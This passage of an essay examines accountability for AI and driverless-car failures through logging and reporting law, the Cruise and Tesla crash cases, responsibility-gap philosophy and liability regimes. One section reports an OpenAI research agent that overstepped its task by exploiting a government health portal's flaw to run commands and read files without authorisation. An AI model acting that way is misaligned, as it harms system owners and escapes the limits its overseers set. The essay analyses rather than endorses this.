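The AI Act's rules are broader but vaguer. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but mostly lets the provider choose which events. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for lawsuits, some of which start years after the harm.

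Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers do not have to report near misses. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

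An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 12 and 19, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026, but because the article covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before those dates. Cars mostly fall outside all three articles because they have their own approval rules.

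### Investigating to learn and investigating to blame

Under the international rules for aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. American pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The reasoning is that people talk more freely when their words will not be used to punish them, and that a frank account is more useful to aviation than a fine.

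This approach is not enough for accountability on its own, because somebody may still deserve punishment or owe compensation. Aviation therefore keeps safety investigations separate from legal proceedings, and American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's findings of probable cause in claims for damages. Courts have to establish the cause again, which is slow, but opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for records that a company has missed or withheld.

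Few AI failures are formally investigated. In the United States, the main source of information on driverless car crashes is the reports that companies must file under a standing order from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The order covers crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report more serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. They report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

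The order produces a count of crashes and facts about each, but no findings of cause. It also leaves out failures that don't result in a crash, such as passing a school bus or blocking a fire engine. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of what happened. Outsiders would most need these items to study abnormal conditions.

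### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

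If investigators applied Cano Córdoba's measures using the woman's true position, the pull-over might well look intentional, because the car could have stayed still but instead moved in almost exactly the way that would drag her. They would need the software's perception log to see that the car was carrying out a normal fallback after a mistake.

Cruise had plenty of evidence. The car had recorded video, and Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that a safety team and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos that night, including one of a trail of blood. By the next morning, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

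Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and Self Drive News reports that the firm interviewed 88 people and examined over 200,000 documents. The firm found that Cruise had planned to play regulators the full video and answer any questions. In some meetings a poor connection kept regulators from seeing the dragging, and staff did not mention it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise also acknowledged that it had not corrected its first press statement, which it issued before the staff involved knew of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed a preoccupation with showing journalists that a human driver had caused the accident.

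Playing the video would not have been a proper account even if the connection had been perfect. Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to explain its conduct, and an actor that plays a video and hopes somebody asks the right question leaves that explanation to the forum.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Cruise had left the dragging out of its earlier reports, but Smith noted that its 30-day report to NHTSA mentioned it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which makes the firm's conclusion seem too lenient.

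California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The state's utilities commission also suspended the taxi service it had licensed, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise later paid $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case, or about $2.1 million in all. Losing its permits mattered far more than these payments for a company that had cost GM billions of dollars. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

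The case also suggests that the problem was Cruise's failure to correct an incomplete report, rather than the reporting deadline. Cruise knew the essential fact within a day, so a deadline of five days instead of one would have made no difference. A duty to correct a report as soon as the company knows it is incomplete would have addressed this failure.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

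On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. According to Carrier Management (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The two were standing beside a parked car.

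Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car in that crash compiled a "snapshot" of what its sensors and software had registered and sent it to Tesla within moments. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. A Tesla software engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database as well.

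Benavides's family sued in 2021 and asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its indexes and that the car had apparently never sent the snapshot of this data. In October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot on a copy of the car's memory within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then conceded that it had held the data all along.

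The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial on whether the car was defective. She refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had all the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing it.

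The plaintiffs turned the snapshot into a video, which both sides welcomed. It shows the Tesla detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. The video established what the car had detected, but not who caused the crash. Tesla's lawyer thought it proved that McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer thought it proved that the car should have warned him that the road was ending.

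Whether a crash appears avoidable can depend on which data survive. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 62 miles an hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 210 feet to stop. If the car had started braking 170 feet from the parked vehicle, it would still have hit it at about 27 miles an hour. But the plaintiffs argued that radar data in the logs Tesla produced late would show that the car had detected the vehicle from more than 350 feet away, which is far enough to stop. The calculation does not prove that Tesla's system should have braked at that distance. Radar systems in cars of that period often filtered out stationary objects to avoid false alarms, and Tesla says that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system.

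In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing that the plaintiffs had used the missing data to suggest a cover-up, and that its handling of records after a crash could not show whether the car had been defective beforehand. Judge Bloom had ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs mention it in closing arguments as a sign of guilt. Missy Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert witness, told the press she thought the jury had been punishing a cover-up.

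Tesla has a good point about liability, since nothing a company does with a file can change how its car behaved years earlier. But accountability is wider than liability. A company that tells a court it has no more data when the key record is on its own servers has failed to give a proper account, whatever the reason. The order to pay costs dealt with that failure directly.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla argues that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). The case is now before a federal appeals court, which Tesla urged on 9 November to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

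### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

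Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out most of the dates, from documents that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
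| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the security flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement is in the news | 97 |

Storing a record does little to limit harm until a person or a monitor checks it. OpenAI deserves some credit for discovering its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal, which it found by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The government had not noticed the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the logs OpenAI used had existed since June, and nobody acted on them for the first 54 days.

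The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had documented the breach by then and the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it. The portal remained online for 34 days after 12 August, and the government's delay accounts for only five of those. OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

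Article 73 would probably not have helped even if it had applied in Australia. The agent was an internal research system, and reading some program files is not obviously a serious incident under the Act's definition. The reporting period also starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the first 54 days would not have counted. Like judging carmakers only on the hazards they knew about, this favours a company that rarely checks its logs. A legal duty to review logs at set intervals would reduce that advantage.

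Unlike the Benavides family, the agency had its own logs, kept on its servers, so its staff could check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. When an AI system acts on somebody else's equipment, the logs on that equipment may be the best check on the AI company's account.

### What companies keep confidential

Companies have good reasons to keep some records private. Video from a robotaxi shows strangers' faces, and crash logs may help competitors copy a design. A public description of a security flaw helps attackers until the flaw is fixed. Lawyers warn that anything a company publishes can be shown to a jury, and engineers may write less frankly if they expect this.

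Most of these reasons justify limiting who sees a record, or when, but not keeping it secret permanently. OpenAI was right not to publish the Medicare flaw in August, but the same security concern was a reason to tell the portal's owner at once. After the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, there was much less security reason to stay silent, yet the public did not learn of the flaw for another nine days. Governments also like to control the timing of disclosure. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

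Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information about emergencies that affect the public. Waymo would not tell San Francisco how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, although people could learn little about how its software works from that figure. It would be sensible to give the regulator the complete record, including the software version and the sensor data, and to tell the public what happened, why, and what was corrected. A regulator can keep trade secrets confidential, but it can also miss problems or lose interest, so other people need enough detail to ask questions.

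Private settlements keep crash evidence out of public view. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and Angulo and the sister of Benavides said they turned down a large confidential offer because they wanted the facts to come out. Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's crash data became public because they refused. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data, and that he could not extract the same file after a crash today.

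## Who is responsible for a failure nobody foresaw

A complete log can show that a driverless car mistook a woman for a road sign, but not whether anyone deserves blame. Staff at Cruise and OpenAI knew what had happened and were slow to tell others, so there was plenty to criticise. It is harder to find fault when a company tests carefully, keeps good records and reports promptly, and its system still hurts someone in a situation nobody had imagined.

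### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. His argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators can control such a machine while it runs, because it is too fast, too complex or too far away.
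4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concluded that there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. If a candle burns a house down in the usual way, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects a candle to explode. Matthias thought this arrangement fails for learning machines. He imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and the building's owner only switched the lift on. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns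 that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

### Objections to each premise

Matthias's first premise is too generous as it stands. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) also treats control and knowledge as conditions for blame, but notes that negligent ignorance is no excuse. An engineer who never tested a car at dusk cannot plead that she did not know how it would behave then. To reach his conclusion, Matthias therefore needs to show that the makers could not have found out with reasonable effort, which is much harder than showing that they did not know.

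One objection to the second premise is that makers usually foresee the kind of failure even when they cannot foresee the instance. The lift's manufacturer knows that some people will sometimes wait too long. Matthias anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people often blame one another on statistical grounds. We blame a man who races through a village at night because he knew he might hit someone, even though he had no idea whom. He did wrong by imposing the risk, and he needed only a rough idea of its size to know that.

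Imposing a risk is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable. If a company estimates the danger honestly and keeps it low, we have no reason to blame it merely because it foresaw the general kind of failure that occurred.

The third premise leaves out the decision to put the machine into use. A company that could not control its car at a dark junction still decided whether the car was on the road that evening. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a car company manager or the head of a road safety agency can be culpable for allowing a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the developers, who often have little say in that decision. Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers, but he called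 this a different point and said there might have been no safer system to sell.

That defence depends on the fourth premise, and it is more convincing for some machines than for others. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because radio signals take up to 20 minutes to arrive, but a town that wants a shuttle bus can hire a driver, or restrict a driverless one to quiet streets in dry weather.

Matthias's argument also fits machines that keep learning in use better than it fits today's driverless taxis. A company generally trains the driving software, tests a version and sends it to the whole fleet, so someone approves each version before its release. An approved version can still behave in ways nobody expected, but the person who approved it is easy to identify, and we can ask what they knew.

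These objections narrow the gap considerably but don't close it. A company may search for hazards as hard as anyone could reasonably ask, warn people about its system's limits, and still injure someone in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. I can see nobody to blame in that case, and Matthias seems right about that.

### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers accept such cases and see nothing new or alarming in them. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. Society accepts this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as is technically feasible, both in total and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges but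 nobody yet agrees on what reasonable care means for AI. They also object that "technically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect while the people exposed to the risk disagree.

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice with several forms, which people can adapt to new technologies as they have before. Peter Königs (2022) challenged those who worry about a responsibility gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. Part of his challenge is easy to meet, because if no one can be blamed, companies have less reason to be careful and victims may find it harder to get compensation. But the law can address both of these practical problems without finding someone to blame.

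Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human ratings cannot bear responsibility, and that only the people who work with them can. Because this training compresses every value into a single score, Sarma argues, a model can count a violation against an option but can never rule the option out. Sarma considers any system with this limit an instrument, however sophisticated, but allows that a machine built on other principles could in theory be more than that. In 2023, a judge fined American lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

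Sarma's conclusion that the machine is not responsible seems right, though a simpler argument for it is that a model has no money or licence to lose. That doesn't mean a person must be responsible instead. Sometimes nobody is, just as nobody is responsible for some landslides that bury houses. Responsibility was easy to assign in the lawyers' case because they could have looked up the citations.

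### More than one gap

Much of this dispute comes from treating blame as the only form of responsibility that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the examples below apply their distinctions to abnormal conditions.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A carefully tested car injures someone in a situation no reasonable test would have included |
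| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she accepted an AI diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision | A city cannot say why the dispatch software it bought sent an ambulance elsewhere during a flood |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody at a taxi company has the task of asking what happens if every car requests help at once |

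The last of these gaps is the most useful to consider for rare failures, because people can close it before anything happens. It also helps explain the culpability gap. If no one is assigned to think about citywide blackouts, each employee can truthfully say after one that it was not their job.

Burton and colleagues, a team of engineers working with a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, follow a system from design to accident and identify a different set of gaps. The first is the semantic gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they can write in its specification. Designers want a car to drive sensibly, but nobody can list every situation it will face or say exactly when it may cross a solid white line to pass an obstacle. This leads to a responsibility gap, because it is hard to blame designers for behaviour they neither specified nor understood. The liability gap is the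 risk that the injured person bears the cost because no one else is legally required to pay.

This account has the advantage of connecting blame to engineering. Burton and colleagues suggest that designers, lawyers and people who know the streets should meet during development to discuss difficult situations found in simulation. They would revise their judgements and principles until these are consistent. If they decide that the car may cross the white line at low speed when it can see 50 metres ahead, they have a better specification and a decision they can defend. The method works only for situations that someone thinks of or a simulator generates, and Burton and colleagues say it leaves open who is responsible for what happens after the design stage.

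### Answering without being blamed

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Ryan, Porter and colleagues build their approach in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* on this idea, which philosophers call answerability. People are answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. An engineer who set a braking threshold has to explain why she chose it. Her explanation may show that she was careless, or that she made a sensible choice that turned out badly.

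Asking people to explain a failure fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than blaming them does, because in his definition the forum, the body they answer to, asks questions before it judges. It also suits safety engineering, which depends on frank reports. Ryan and colleagues want engineers to include a diagram in the safety case that links each person, company and regulator to the decisions, actions and omissions they are responsible for. The diagram can show an AI system as a cause of harm, but not as a party that has to answer for it.

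The diagram could show in advance that a task has no owner, or that its owner lacks the means to do it. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) similarly require that at least one person have both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. Few people in a large company have both, because the engineers who understand a driving model rarely decide where the cars go, and the executives who make that decision may not understand the model.

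If nobody assigns these roles, blame tends to fall on whoever is nearest the failure, a pattern known as the moral crumple zone. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) expects this to happen to people who supervise swarms of rescue drones. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar risk in medicine, where a clinician can become a "liability sink" who bears the legal consequences of an AI system's advice whether she followed it or overrode it.

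### One injury and four ways to compensate it

The law has several ways to make someone pay damages, and they differ in how much they depend on fault. Suppose a company builds and runs driverless shuttles in a European town. The wind tears a bouncy castle from a school fair and rolls it into the road. The shuttle's software mistakes the plastic for steam and drives on. The castle catches on the shuttle, and a trailing rope pulls over a woman on the pavement, breaking her hip. The company's list of hazards includes fallen branches, loose tyres and stray dogs, but nobody had thought of a bouncy castle.

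| Type of claim | What the woman has to show | How the claim can fail | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone took too little care, and harm of this kind was foreseeable | The company was reasonably careful | The careless person or their employer |
| Product defect | The shuttle was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this injured her | The shuttle met that standard, or nobody could have discovered the defect | The manufacturer |
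| Strict liability for vehicles | The shuttle injured her while in operation | An exception applies, such as an extraordinary outside event | The vehicle's keeper, usually through an insurer |
| No-fault compensation | An accident injured her | The scheme does not cover the injury | A public or industry fund |

Negligence is the hardest of these for her to prove. If a human driver had carelessly driven into the castle, the bus company would have to pay for its employee's mistake under the rule of vicarious liability. The shuttle has no driver, and software cannot legally be negligent, so she has to find a careless decision by someone at the company. Burton and colleagues propose that the law should be neutral between people and technology. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its drivers with machines, even if the machines were no safer.

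The company's safety case would be important evidence. Ryan and colleagues expect courts to use such documents to establish who had which duty, and they think it would be unreasonable to find negligence where someone had diligently followed good practice. But engineers have not agreed on what good practice is for machine learning, even though hundreds of AI standards exist, so the company and the woman could each find an expert who supports them.

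Strict liability is simpler because it does not depend on how careful anyone was. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle generally has to compensate people it injures, whether or not the driver made a mistake. A woman injured because a car's software confused plastic with steam would not need to know why it did so to claim compensation.

No-fault compensation also leaves no defendant. Since 1974, New Zealand has paid for accident victims' treatment and up to 80% of their lost earnings, and in exchange they generally cannot sue for compensation. Matthias said society already does something similar when nobody is at fault, by sharing the cost through taxes and insurance. The woman would be paid quickly, but no court would ask the company why its shuttle kept moving.

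The types of claim that compensate her most reliably therefore also produce the least explanation of the failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against assuming that new liability rules solve the whole problem. A company that can easily afford compensation may change little, and risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone creates no claim. A country that relies on strict liability or a fund needs another body to investigate, such as a safety board that can demand the shuttle's logs.

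### What counts as foreseeable

The negligence claim depends largely on how specifically one describes the accident. Anyone could have foreseen that a shuttle would some day meet a large object it did not recognise, even if nobody could have predicted a bouncy castle with a trailing rope.

Courts have long dealt with this question. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion nobody expected. The House of Lords held that the explosion did not have to be foreseeable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

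A defendant is not liable merely because the kind of harm was foreseeable, since almost any kind is. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had gone over the fence about six times in 30 years, so the club knew it could happen, but the House of Lords decided that the risk was too small to require a higher fence. Judges in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, an Australian shipping case, added in 1966 that a small risk still calls for action if it is easy to remove.

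The American judge Learned Hand put the same considerations into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that an injury like the woman's costs €300,000, and that the company's whole fleet would cause one involving a bouncy castle every 500 years. P × L is then €600 a year, and nobody would expect the company to spend €50,000 a year on teaching its shuttles about bouncy castles.

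Now suppose that unrecognised objects of all kinds cause two such injuries a year, for an expected harm of €600,000. If slowing down for every large object the software cannot identify would cost €200,000 a year in delays and prevent even half of the injuries, not slowing down would be negligent. The accident is the same in both calculations, but the hazard is now described as strange objects in general rather than one strange object.

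The broader description of the hazard seems right whenever a single precaution would deal with the whole class. Under that description, the company isn't excused because it never thought of bouncy castles, but it doesn't have to list every possible hazard either. It needs a sensible fallback for any hazard it didn't list. Lawyers for injured people will be tempted to broaden the description further, until the hazard is simply "something unexpected". No particular precaution follows from a description that broad, so it can't show that the company should have done anything differently.

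### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it much easier to bring a claim over a defective product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, and the 1985 rules covered products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

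Under the directive, software is a product. A company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, and the product's first commercial use counts as putting it into service. The rules therefore apply to a robotaxi company even if it never sells a car. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

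A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. This largely removes the excuse Matthias gave the lift manufacturer, that the machine had changed since it left the factory. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product was launched, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control.

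The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive allows the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court may require it in a form she can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

It also allows courts to presume what she cannot prove. They must presume that the product is defective if:

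- the company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The first of these presumptions would apply to a company that wrongly told a court it had no crash data, as Tesla did in Benavides. The third is less certain to help the woman with the broken hip, because every part of the shuttle worked as built, and the company will argue that a performance limit is not a malfunction. She could instead rely on a broader rule for technically complex cases. If either the defect or its link to her injury is excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

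The most important defence for an unforeseen failure is that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer has to prove this, and what it knew itself is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. The relevant period continues for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If a university publishes a study of how driving software reacts to billowing plastic while the manufacturer still controls the shuttle's software, the manufacturer can no longer rely on the defect having been undiscoverable before the launch.

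Whether anyone could have discovered the defect also depends on how it is described. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the shuttle did not recognise bouncy castles, but an afternoon of tests with odd objects would have revealed that it drove into large objects it could not identify. An English court faced a similar question under the old rules in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some bags of blood carried the virus, even though nobody at the time could test a particular bag for it.

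If other courts follow that reasoning, the defence will seldom protect makers of driverless vehicles, since the industry's own standard, ISO 21448, tells them to expect hazards they have not yet identified. I doubt courts will go quite that far. Knowing only that unidentified hazards exist is weaker knowledge than the doctors had, because they knew which virus to worry about.

Member states must bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026, and the outcome may still vary between countries. Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence for all products under the old directive. Other states may remove it for specific categories of product if they can show a public interest, and a country could do this for driverless vehicles. National law also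 determines how far victims can recover for losses such as pain and suffering.

The directive makes it harder for companies to avoid paying by blaming one another. When several are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. A company also cannot reduce its liability because someone outside the supply chain contributed to the harm, such as the school that failed to tie down its bouncy castle. Where nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, member states may use a compensation scheme, preferably one that does not draw on public money.

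But the rules protect only individuals, and only against death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property not used exclusively for work. Under such a law, Matthias's executive would get nothing for his missed meeting, nor would San Francisco for the hours its dispatchers spent on hold to Waymo. If a stalled car delayed an ambulance, the patient would have to show that the delay made her condition worse.

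### Naming the responsible party in advance

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 identifies who must answer for a self-driving vehicle before the vehicle carries anyone. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The Act generally protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

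The Act also sets a standard that does not depend on listing hazards. The government must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver who saw a bouncy castle rolling towards her would slow down, even if her training had never covered one. The regulator can ask why the shuttle did not, and can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, and senior managers can be personally liable.

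A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The woman would be paid without waiting for the insurer and the software company to settle their dispute. This separates compensating the victim from explaining the failure more clearly than the EU's arrangement does, because she does not have to prove a defect and the named company still has to account to the regulator.

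The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need detailed regulations before they can take effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until the authorisation system starts, no company has the duties of an authorised self-driving entity. Once it starts, the regulator will still have to decide how much a careful and competent driver would have noticed, including when a driverless vehicle fails in a way that no human driver ever has.

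## What regulators require for abnormal conditions

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act makes a named company responsible for a self-driving car before the car carries anyone. Regulators still have to decide what that company must do about abnormal conditions, which nobody can list in full. Their rules differ on five questions.

| Question | California, driverless cars | US federal rules, all vehicles | EU AI Act, high-risk AI | US rules, medical devices with AI |
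|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the operating conditions? | The company, subject to the state's approval | The company | The supplier, by stating an intended purpose | The manufacturer, by stating an intended use |
| What must the company show before use? | Test miles and a safety case | Its own certificate that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Risk management, test results and technical documents, which many suppliers assess themselves | Usually evidence that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale |
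| What must happen at the limit? | A controlled stop, away from traffic where practicable | No general rule for driving software | A person must be able to stop the system safely | It depends on the device |
| What does the regulator learn afterwards? | Crashes, stranded cars, system failures, miles driven | Crashes and safety defects | Serious incidents | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
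| What sanction can follow? | Limits on the fleet, area or hours, or loss of the permit | Recalls and civil penalties | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | Recalls, seizures and court orders |

In all four regimes, the company sets the initial limits of normal operation. Narrow limits reduce what it has to prove, but they also reduce the number of customers it can serve, so it has a commercial reason to widen them. The regimes differ most in who checks those limits and when.

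### The safety case in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They are the biggest change since the state first allowed driverless testing and services in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, still has its own requirements.

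A company that wants to carry paying passengers must first specify its operational design domain. It must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain, and describe what they do when they reach its edge. The California DMV also asks for a list of conditions in which the cars cannot operate reliably. Its examples include bad weather, traffic and road features, but not power cuts.

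The company then has to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For self-driving heavy trucks, which the state previously banned, each figure is 500,000 miles. Testing over these distances can expose a poor system, but it cannot show that a good one is safe. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 miles without an injury supports an upper limit of 3,000 injuries per 100 million miles, about 39 times the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

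Regulators therefore rely mostly on the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to show that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The phrase "exacerbating injury" is relevant to a taxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anyone. The company has to cover 14 subjects in the safety case or explain why any of them does not apply.

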